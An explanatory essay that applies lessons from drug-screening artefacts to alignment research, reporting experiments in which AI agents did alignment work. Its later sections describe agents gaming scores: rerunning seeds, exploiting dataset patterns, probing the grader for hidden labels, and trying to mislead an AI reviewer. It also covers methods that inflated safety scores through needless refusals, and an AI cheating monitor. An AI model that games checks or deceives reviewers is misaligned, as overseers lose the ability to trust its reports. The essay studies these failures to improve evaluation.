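*A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation* (Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg, 1999) introduced the Z′-factor, which measures how cleanly an assay separates its positive and negative controls. Suppose the positive controls average 100, the negative controls average 20, and both standard deviations are 5. Then Z′ = 1 − 3 × (5 + 5) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.625. Nearly all the positive controls will read above 85, three standard deviations below their average, and nearly all the negative controls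 will read below 35, three above theirs. The gap between 35 and 85 is 50 units, or 62.5% of the distance between the averages. If both standard deviations doubled, the gap would shrink to 20 units and Z′ would fall to 0.25.

Laboratories disagree about what counts as a good value. *A phenotypic in vitro assay of mouse oocyte maturation*, a search for new contraceptives published in May 2026, treats any value above 0.5 as excellent. Harvard's ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility treats 0.5 as the minimum for a large screen and calls only values above 0.9 "excellent". It also warns that full screens rarely match the quality of a pilot run with controls.

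The formula has no term for the compounds being tested or for the disease. An assay for the wrong protein could score 0.9 if its controls separated cleanly, and so could an alignment benchmark that measured the wrong behaviour. The Assay Guidance Manual, a handbook from Eli Lilly and a US government research centre, therefore tells laboratories to check an assay's biological relevance as well as its statistical performance.

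### How a compound produces a false signal

Most assays measure the target indirectly, through a signal such as light or colour, and a compound can change that signal without acting on the target in any useful way. A coloured compound may absorb light before it reaches the detector, and a fluorescent one adds its own light.

Other compounds do disable the target, but they would disable many other proteins in the same way. *Activity artifacts in drug discovery and different facets of compound promiscuity* describes compounds that bond chemically to proteins, and others that capture the metal ions an enzyme needs to work. Such a compound can look potent in a plate that contains only one kind of protein.

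The third common cause is clumping. At micromolar concentrations in water, many drug-like molecules form particles called colloidal aggregates. Proteins stick to these particles and stop working. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* gives the example of clotrimazole, an antifungal medicine that blocks three unrelated enzymes this way.

In *Screening in a spirit haunted world* (2006), Brian Shoichet recalls that his laboratory discovered the effect by accident. The group was looking for compounds that block β-lactamase, an enzyme bacteria use to destroy penicillin. It found many, but they also blocked unrelated enzymes.

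In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Promiscuous Inhibitors from Virtual and High-Throughput Screening* (2002), McGovern, Caselli and colleagues set out to explain such compounds. They began with 15 compounds that different teams had reported as active against targets as varied as a malaria enzyme, the insulin receptor and prions. All 15 blocked several unrelated enzymes.

The experiments contradicted two ordinary explanations for the false hits. If the compounds had bonded permanently to the enzyme, it would have stayed blocked after dilution, but it recovered. If they had blocked the enzyme by unfolding it, urea, which also unfolds proteins, should have strengthened their effect, but it weakened the effect or left it unchanged.

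The best clue came from using ten times as much enzyme. The compound's molecules outnumbered the enzyme's by at least a thousand to one, so the extra enzyme should have made almost no difference. Instead, the team needed from 4 to more than 50 times as much compound to get the same effect. This makes sense if each particle contains a great many molecules, because there would then be few particles and the extra enzyme would soon overwhelm them.

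McGovern and colleagues confirmed the idea by observing particles with light scattering and an electron microscope. The particles were 30 to 400 nanometres across, while the enzymes measured 5 to 19 nanometres at their longest. An ordinary inhibitor formed no particles, and its strength did not change when the team added more enzyme.

The team then tested 30 compounds from the screening collection of the drug company Pharmacia, and 20 behaved the same way. In total, 35 of the 45 compounds were aggregators. The Pharmacia sample favoured compounds that had been hits in several screens, so we can't infer from these results how common aggregation is in a whole library.

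### The detergent test

*Effect of detergent on "promiscuous" inhibitors* (2003) showed that a much simpler test, adding a small amount of detergent, can separate aggregators from true inhibitors. A molecule that blocks the enzyme on its own keeps working after a chemist adds detergent. Detergent breaks up the particles that aggregators form, so if a compound stops working, the particles were probably responsible.

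Repeating the original assay would not have exposed the aggregators, because they would have produced the same false hits again. Adding detergent exposes them because it changes a condition that the artefact depends on, while hardly affecting a real hit. An alignment researcher could apply the same reasoning by removing the clues a model could use to recognise a test, then checking whether its good behaviour remains.

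Shoichet's group next measured how common aggregation is among ordinary screening compounds. In a random sample of 298, 19% blocked β-lactamase at 30 micromolar without detergent but not with it. At 5 micromolar, only 1.4% did. Screening at a lower concentration prevents most of these false hits but makes weak, real inhibitors harder to detect.

Two computer models predicted which of the 298 compounds would aggregate, and were right for 89% and 80% of them. The second model was about as accurate as one that labeled every compound clean, which would have been right about 81% of the time because about 19% of the compounds aggregated at the higher concentration. Shoichet recommends settling doubtful cases by experiment.

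The group then applied the detergent test to an entire library. *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) reports a screen of 70,563 compounds from a collection at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of these, 1,274 blocked β-lactamase, and 1,204 of those (95%) were sensitive to detergent. The researchers bought fresh samples of 31 compounds and retested them in slower, separate experiments, and the results agreed with the screen for 29 of them.

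In *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008), researchers used mass spectrometry, counter-screens and X-ray crystallography to find out how each of the remaining 70 hits worked.

| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Screened | 70,563 |
| Blocked β-lactamase | 1,274 |
| Detergent-sensitive, so classed as aggregators | 1,204 |
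| β-lactams, which bond to the enzyme | 25 |
| Reactive compounds that bond to many proteins | 12 |
| Other aggregators, or results that did not repeat | 33 |
| Specific, reversible inhibitors | **0** |

The 25 β-lactams were real inhibitors, but chemists already knew that this chemical family, which includes penicillin, acts on the enzyme. If the β-lactams count as successes, 2% of the 1,274 hits were real. None of the hits was the kind of new, well-behaved inhibitor that a chemist would want to develop.

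The library did contain a few weak inhibitors, which the researchers found by docking. A computer program fits a model of each molecule into a model of the protein and scores the fit. They used the scores to choose 16 compounds from the same library, then tested them at higher concentrations than in the original screen. Two were modest inhibitors, and chemists later made a related compound that bound more strongly. Two out of 16 are too few to compare the methods precisely, but they show that a screen with more than a thousand false hits can also miss real ones.

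The 95% figure comes from one enzyme and an experiment designed to reveal aggregators, so it is not a reliable estimate of the normal rate. A laboratory that includes detergent in its assay from the start will avoid most false hits from aggregators. Detergent is harder to use in tests on living cells because it can damage them. Shoichet suggests using albumin, a blood protein, when detergent is unsuitable.

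He also lists other checks, such as adding more enzyme, spinning the sample to remove particles, and looking for the particles directly. Few of these prove much alone, but together they provide strong evidence. The collection of nuisance compounds is a reference set of compounds known to cause false signals, including five classic aggregators. A laboratory can run it through a new assay before a screen begins to see which kinds of interference will produce hits.

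### Testing every compound at several doses

The researchers in the β-lactamase screen tested every compound at seven or more concentrations, so they had a dose-response curve for each of the 1,204 aggregators. The curves were not enough to rule out the false hits, because although aggregators tend to have unusually steep curves, some don't, and some true inhibitors have steep curves too.

Dose-response curves are much better than single-dose screens at finding real hits. In *Quantitative high-throughput screening*, Inglese, Auld and colleagues (2006) measured the difference by testing 60,793 compounds on pyruvate kinase, an enzyme that helps cells release energy from sugar. They tested each compound at seven or more concentrations, in fivefold steps. The screen used 368 plates and took 30 hours, with an average Z′ of 0.87.

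From the full curves, Inglese and colleagues identified 5,480 active compounds, though 61% were active mostly at the highest dose. They then looked at the readings from 11 micromolar alone to see what a conventional single-concentration screen would have found. They tried thresholds of three and six standard deviations from the average.

| Result at 11 micromolar | Threshold of three SD | Threshold of six SD |
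|---|---|---|
| Compounds counted as hits | 1,461 | 539 |
| Hits with no activity on the full curve | 30 (2%) | 5 (1%) |
| Clear actives missed | 845 (40%) | 1,602 (75%) |

The looser threshold missed two in five of the "clear actives", even though this group excludes compounds active only at the highest dose. The stricter threshold removed 25 false hits but missed another 757 clear actives. A laboratory normally wouldn't notice these losses, because it retests only the compounds that pass.

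The high Z′ could not prevent the losses because it measures only how well the controls separate. Of the 5,480 active compounds, 4,819 were weak, needing more than 10 micromolar to produce half of their full effect, so many of them would fall below a threshold at 11 micromolar.

Small differences between samples can also decide whether a compound passes. The library contained 22 active compounds in duplicate, from different suppliers, and about half of the pairs differed significantly in strength. Two samples of resveratrol, a compound found in grapes, had nearly the same full concentration-response curves, but one would have passed a 50% threshold at 2.3 micromolar and the other would have failed.

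Because the wells were smaller, testing seven doses required the robots to handle only 1.75 times as many plates as in a conventional single-dose screen. Inglese and colleagues argue that avoiding a separate round of retesting makes up for the extra handling. They also tested 1,120 compounds three times and found that both strong and weak compounds gave consistent results.

Consistent results can still be artefacts, however, and the 2% rate of false hits does not include these. Inglese and colleagues called a hit false if its full curve, from the same assay, showed no activity, so an artefact that grew stronger with the dose would have counted as real. Their assay, like the Chagas disease screen, relied on light from luciferase, so a compound that blocked luciferase could produce a convincing curve. Some flavonoids, which are plant compounds, did block luciferase, while others acted on pyruvate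 kinase.

This largely explains why the false-hit rate was 2% in one screen and about 95% in the other. The 2% measures inconsistency within an assay, whereas the 95% comes from a test of why the compounds were active. An alignment team that trained a model on increasing amounts of data would face the same limit. A steady rise in the benchmark score would make luck a less likely explanation, but the score could also rise because the model was refusing more requests.

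### Filters for suspicious structures

Recognising a troublesome compound from its structure can save chemists weeks of testing. In 2010, Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway published a list of structural patterns found in false hits and called compounds with these patterns pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. Software can quickly search a library for the patterns and flag every match.

According to *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS*, the compounds used to create the list had been active in several screens that used AlphaScreen, regardless of the target. AlphaScreen detects binding through light from pairs of tiny beads. A compound that interferes with this light may cause no trouble in an assay that works differently, and such an assay may have problems that the list does not cover. The PAINS patterns also do not cover known aggregators, so a compound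 can pass the filter and still fail the detergent test.

Capuzzi and colleagues argued in *Phantom PAINS* (2017) that the filters wrongly flag good compounds. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* reports the same criticism and recommends orthogonal tests to check whether a flagged compound really acts on its target. It also notes that university laboratories may lack access to several kinds of assay, which helps explain why a quick filter is attractive.

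*Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found PAINS structures in 12 of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines, or 3%. A company that automatically rejected every match would have lost these drugs. But they don't show that the filter is usually wrong, because the paper did not count how many flagged compounds had failed. The filter could be right about most compounds and still be too crude to use for final decisions.

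The bacterial virulence study used it more cautiously. Only one of its 44 final hits had a PAINS alert, and the researchers kept that compound. They also tested separately for compounds that blocked the light-producing protein in their assay, which gave direct evidence about one way their results could be false.

PAINS filters remain in common use. *How Reliable Is In Silico ADMET Profiling?*, published in November 2026, reports that the filters in two software packages agreed completely on the same compounds. This agreement is weak evidence that the results are correct, because both packages search for structural fragments taken from earlier reports of false positives. If those fragments wrongly mark a compound as a false positive, both packages will probably flag it.

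### What happened as virtual libraries grew

Physical screens rarely go far beyond a million compounds, but docking can cover billions because a computer can score a molecule before anyone makes it. Suppliers now offer huge catalogues of made-to-order molecules. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) report in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* that the number of readily available molecules grew from 3.5 million in 2016 to more than 29 billion.

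They wanted to know whether this growth produced better candidates or only more errors. They docked 344 million molecules against a dopamine receptor, over 1.3 billion against the σ2 receptor, and over 1.6 billion against a serotonin receptor. They then drew random samples of increasing size from each set of results, starting at 100,000 molecules, to see what a smaller library would have produced.

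The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved as the library grew. Once the library exceeded a million molecules, each tenfold increase in its size brought roughly the same gain, with no sign of levelling off. The scores also partly predicted whether a molecule would bind. In earlier work on the dopamine and σ2 receptors, researchers had made and tested about 500 molecules from across the scoring range. The share that bound to the receptor rose as scores improved until it reached a plateau, and larger libraries contained more molecules with scores in the plateau range.

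Many of the molecules with the very highest scores, however, scored well because of errors in the docking program. In the full σ2 library, over 98% of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer, meaning the program had placed some of their hydrogen atoms incorrectly. Such errors almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with an example. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that ranks at the top because of a flaw in the scoring, and that a laboratory can test only 100 molecules. A library of one million contains ten artefacts, which take up ten of the tests. A library of one billion contains 10,000, which take up all 100 tests, even though artefacts are no more common in the larger library.

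The rare, extreme errors that probability theory predicts occurred here in a real search. They are hard to prevent by fixing the docking program in advance. The flaws differed between receptors. For the dopamine receptor, for example, many artefacts were molecules in strained shapes that they would be unlikely to adopt in reality. Researchers usually test a program on a small set of known molecules first, but a flaw that affects one molecule in 100,000 will probably not appear in that test.

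As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues propose taking some candidates from below the very top of the ranking. They simulated a laboratory that picked 20 molecules from each of five bands, starting with ranks 1 to 100 and 101 to 1,000 and continuing down to rank 1,000,000. For the larger libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. They also suggest rescoring the best molecules with a second program that has different flaws, which is a computer version of an orthogonal test.

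Choosing from lower ranks does little harm in a library of a billion molecules, because the top million may have very similar scores and about the same chance of binding. A leaderboard of 150 training methods may have only a handful of good candidates, so an alignment team that skipped the top few could lose the best ones. A second, different test would suit the team better. Spreading the picks also doesn't help with ordinary scoring errors, which affect molecules throughout the ranking. Lyu and colleagues suspect that rare artefacts also become a greater problem in physical screens as the screens grow, but their evidence comes from docking.

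Their study also complicates the assumption that a wider search must draw on worse candidates. Many chemists, including Shoichet and Irwin, had believed that screening worked because ordinary libraries contained many molecules resembling natural substances and existing drugs. Of the 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock, 0.42% were identical or nearly identical to natural substances or existing drugs. In a made-to-order library of about 3 billion, the share was 19,000 times smaller. Yet docking these newer libraries had produced potent molecules at high hit rates, and the successful molecules did not resemble natural substances either. The base rate may fall as a search expands, but less familiar candidates are not enough to show that it has.

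Docking scores are predictions, and laboratories have tested very few of them. According to *virtual screening validated*, Shoichet and Irwin's laboratory has published results for 11 targets, with 6.3 billion molecules docked and 3,729 of them tested in experiments, or about one in every 1.7 million.

Liu, Mailhot and colleagues later tested the effect of library size directly in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, and found that a bigger library raised the hit rate. This is compatible with the artefacts at the top of the σ2 ranking, because they filled only a small part of the list and the larger library also supplied many more good candidates below them. A laboratory can benefit from these extra candidates if it has a way to deal with the artefacts and enough capacity to test more than a handful of molecules.

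*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, from July 2026, describes a method that uses chemical similarity to choose which molecules to dock, which avoids scoring the whole library. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found half of the high-scoring ones after docking 0.03% of the library, and 80% after docking 0.15%. When the researchers stopped the search early, a substantially higher share of the molecules they tested in the laboratory were real hits. They think this is because an early search mostly finds large families of related molecules, which seem more likely to contain compounds that work.

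## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Anthropic published two large experiments in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research. In both, people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents did nearly everything else. The agents scored far higher than human researchers had. Some of their gains were false hits, and the researchers found the cause of several. Earlier in the year, in a smaller project that Anthropic supported, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) built an agent that trains safety failures such as sycophancy out of language models.

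### A strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they will not always notice when such a system is wrong. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of this problem. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels training examples, often wrongly. The agents use those labels to train a model about eight times larger, aiming for it to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

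The score is the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

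The agents worked mainly on a task in which a model judges which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for this task, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked in parallel, read each other's findings on a shared forum and exchanged code. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

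The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They worked for more hours than two people could have in a week, and they were free to invent methods, while the human score comes from tuning existing ones. Several of the methods the agents invented are meant to identify which of the teacher's labels are reliable. One that scored 0.75 keeps the half of the labels that best fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples. Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive but described this one as alien.

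The agents had developed all these methods on the chat task. Wen and colleagues tested whether two of them would also work in mathematics and coding, where a model judges whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both. The other worked in mathematics but failed in coding because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

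They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the signal they got from the model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to compare answers. One attempt can't show that the method fails at that scale, but testing two methods on two new datasets and running one production trial also gives little evidence that a score of 0.97 carries over.

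### Higher scores without a solution

The agents never had the correct labels. They could send their predictions to a separate scoring program as often as they liked and get back a score. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from the data beforehand, but the agents still found four kinds of trick, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some gains were due to luck. In the extreme case, an agent trained models using the same method with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next one, so the winner's curse applied at every round.

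Other shortcuts came from patterns in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem is often the right one, so an agent could judge solutions by counting answers and ignore the teacher. In coding, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and then which of these groups contained more correct solutions.

The scoring program also leaked information. Agents could change part of a submission and see from the score whether the change was right, and they recovered some of the hidden labels this way. In the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. This let them check whether the programs worked, but the point of the experiment was to learn how to train a model when no such check exists.

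Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Wen and colleagues had included a test that might have exposed the shortcuts. For each task, they also scored the methods on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differed from the training data. In mathematics this second set came from a different collection of problems, and in coding it contained harder ones. Methods that exploited patterns in the data passed this test too, because the same patterns were present in the new problems. The most common answer was probably still a good guess, and the solutions probably still showed which model had written them. Unlike adding detergent in a drug screen, switching to harder coding problems does not remove the cause of the artefact.

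The agents' scores also included results from the second set, so the agents could select methods that did well on it. Wen and colleagues conclude that future work should test methods on entirely new datasets. They had kept mathematics and coding out of the main search for this purpose, so the transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97.

Other groups have had similar trouble. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact. It reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that it was hard to predict in which runs they would cheat.

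### Ten behaviours and a hidden benchmark

Two of the same researchers worked on the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which closes several of these gaps. Its agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and were never shown the test questions. The held-out benchmark belonged to a separate user account, and the agents' account could not read it. The frozen write-ups also stopped agents from explaining a lucky result after the fact.

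The geometric mean made it harder to gain from a flaw in one benchmark. To score well on jailbreaks, for example, a method had to make the model resist harmful requests whether they were disguised with a string of extra characters, as a role-play, or by rewording.

Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, partly because errors can go unnoticed in research that is hard to supervise, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues. For each behaviour they picked a small model with a lot of room to improve, so the study used five different models.

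| Behaviour | Model | Share of gap closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Dataset |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Dataset |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Dataset and format |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Dataset |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Dataset and format |
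| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Only the scenarios |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Only the scenarios |
| Hallucination (claims the source does not support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Dataset |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Dataset |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Dataset |

The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. The evidence is weaker for privacy and power seeking, because their held-out items came from a benchmark the agents were already optimising.

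Petri, the open-ended audit, was a more independent check. Its AI auditor talks to the model for one, three or five turns, and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods improved the score for almost every behaviour and length of conversation. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The agents did not make more progress where they tried more methods. They tried 221 methods for sycophancy and closed 26% of the gap, but only 44 for reward hacking and closed 96%. In another sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted the kinds of training the agents could use. Agents that could only train the model on example answers closed 4.5% of the gap, although they proposed more methods than any other group. Agents that could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%. Each result comes from a single run,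 but the differences are large. A drug company would face the same problem, however many compounds it tested, if its library contained none of the right kind.

### How far the leaderboard predicted the audit

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard for two of the behaviours. Lower audit scores are safer.

| Behaviour | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
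|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the top method did no better than the one near the middle. The method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score, but the audit found that it made the model more deceptive than before training.

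Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may be unable to produce any more general improvement, the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or the gains may continue but too slowly to detect with four methods per behaviour. Flaws in the benchmarks that mainly benefit the top methods would produce the same pattern. Whichever explanation is right, the benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones well, but there is little evidence that they could rank the decent ones.

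### Searching with one benchmark

To test whether the combination of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others the team had not used, the figures were 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

The same method closed 69% of the gap on a fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, which was the held-out test for prompt injection in the main study. A team that had tested its best method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked generally. One held-out benchmark is therefore a modest safeguard, even when the agents can't access it.

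In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods, with each team working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On three benchmarks the teams had not seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average, improving results on one and worsening them on the other two.

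Needless refusals explain part of this. Chen and colleagues rejected some methods because they made the model refuse more harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, those methods had closed 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for the methods they accepted. One rejected method left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened when agents tried to improve all ten of the study's safety measures at once in much larger models. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri as the score. The best accepted submission scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest score was 48.0, but every model that scored above 21.6 refused too many harmless requests.

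The accepted winner barely passed the refusal check. A second team's winner, a 72-billion-parameter model, passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When agents submit hundreds of models and the safest-looking one wins, the winner is likely to be close to the limit of any check that trades off against safety. It may also have scored well on that check by luck. Repeating the refusal test on fresh conversations would show whether these two models really pass.

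The capability check also let some losses through. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check had only 200 test items for this ability, so it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that a capability is unchanged.

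Noise could explain any one of these falls, but it can't easily explain ten out of ten. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, ten falls would happen about once in 1,000 studies. The runs used the same test items, and some started from the same model, so ten falls by chance would be more likely than that. The pattern still suggests that the safety training usually lowered scores, which the check missed because it tested each method separately.

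### Cheating in the August study

An AI monitor read the records of 1,601 methods and flagged 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. In ten, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approves methods. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

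Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The tighter design probably helped, since agents had no scored answers to work with. But the monitor could only find what an agent's reasoning and actions revealed, and it ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may be different.

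### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all of them, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the behaviours, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero.

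The people could not see a result and revise their ideas, whereas the agents could do so about 150 times for each behaviour. The scoring rule also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because a good idea that fails on one benchmark gets zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' figure is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

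By a rough calculation, this bias could make the agents appear to win by about 1.6 standard deviations even if all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. The best of 150 methods would then score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of the roughly four human ideas per behaviour would score about 1.0 above. Chen and colleagues also averaged out some of the luck in the human scores by training each idea with three random seeds. The size of the bias in real scores depends on how noisy they are. The bias can't explain the gains on Petri, which played no part in choosing the methods.

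Anthropic's own summary makes the gap look wider by comparing the best method from each agent run, which averaged 85% on deception, with all six human proposals, which averaged 20%. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller difference.

The best human idea for reducing deception differed from the agents' winning idea mainly in the details. Both involved training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. In this case at least, the agents' advantage may have come from refining the idea rather than from having a better one.

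Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their scores, which were similar across 30 runs with such a starting point and 30 without. Wen and colleagues had found that agents with different starting directions improved much faster than agents without them, but they had compared only one team of nine in each condition. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams in each condition for jailbreaks. Five different human ideas made the early proposals more varied, but the effect was gone within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. The two problems may differ, but Chen and colleagues' result rests on more runs.

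The experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had no human competitors, so Chen and colleagues compared the agent's result with the released model's. The agent closed 65% of the gap on Petri in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Its method used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the agent used Petri as its assay, and Chen and colleagues caution that a result on ten measured failures does not directly apply to alignment overall.

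### Why the title changed

The later version of the paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers already know how to measure. The abstract now says the methods "largely" preserve general capability and describes the human methods as "one-shot". The first version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the later one refers to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations.

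The main results are the same in both versions. Chen and colleagues give no reason for the edits, but each one corresponds to a weakness in the evidence. Instruction-following scores fell, the people had no chance to revise their ideas, and some benchmarks rewarded refusal. The new title more fairly describes what the experiments support.

### Agents that learn from each result

One could fairly object that the statistics of blind screening do not apply to a research agent, because it reads each result before choosing the next experiment. Wen and colleagues give an example from their development work. A blind search may abandon a whole line of research based only on a bad score, whereas an agent can read the training log, find that a setting made the training unstable, fix it and rerun the experiment.

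Chen and colleagues tested part of this by removing the forum through which agents shared results. The share of the gap closed for sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This drop is consistent with the agents learning from each other, but it is smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same set-up.

The best evidence for the objection comes from outside Anthropic. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It has eight AI research tasks, one of which involves making models resist adversarial prompts. The models only plan and interpret experiments, and the same separate AI coder carries out the experiments for all of them. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and the same 40-hour limit on processor time.

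The study's main measure is the compute that the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert. Selection favours the experts in this study, because the model's average performance is compared with that of the best of at least two experts on each task. The ratio for OpenAI's older model o1 was only 0.07. It often only varied the settings of its first working solution, which is close to a blind search.

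An agent that chooses its experiments better needs fewer of them, which should reduce the number of chance hits. But the experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it could mistake a lucky result for a real improvement and base its next experiments on it.

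The agents' advantage also depends on having a good score to learn from. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the model only that its work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts Opus was compared with could see their scores. Still, alignment researchers often have no reliable score and have to build their own.

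Learning from results does not remove artefacts, because the agent also learns from flaws in the score. A blind search exploits a flaw only by chance, but an agent that sees its score rise after making the model refuse more can make further changes of the same kind. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to have accurate scores that were hard to cheat, and their auditor found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. In the mathematics and coding tasks of Wen and colleagues, where the scores had flaws, agents that could learn from results found shortcuts that the test designers had missed.

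## Experiments on how often AI agents report false findings

Researchers can measure how often an agent's findings are false by rechecking each claim on fresh data, or by giving the agent data in which there is nothing to find. Two papers from November 2026 used these approaches, and both found that agents without statistical safeguards were wrong very often. Other studies looked at whole research papers written by agents and found that some of the reported results did not match the agents' experiments at all.

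### Agents that look for patterns in a model's behaviour

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests agents that query a target model and report general patterns in its answers. Claiming a general pattern takes more evidence than reporting a single example. An agent that gets three pictures of orange cats might report that the model favours orange cats, though three pictures are far too few to tell.

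The tasks were harmless. The agents looked for dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English, topics on which a model drops hedging words, and prompts that produce cats of a certain colour or mostly right-handed people. They also looked for kinds of pattern that an image model can or cannot complete symmetrically. An agent could search for sycophancy or deception in the same way.

Madras and colleagues rechecked every reported pattern with 100 fresh queries and a significance test. They then estimated the share of false claims by doubling the share of claims with a new p-value above 0.5. This works because a false claim's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of false claims will have a p-value above 0.5, while real patterns rarely will. Simply counting failed tests could have included real but small effects.

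Five existing search methods, none of which included a statistical test, had estimated false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. One agent reported that an image model completed half-hidden Chinese characters less than 90% of the time, but the model succeeded on 95 of 100 new queries.

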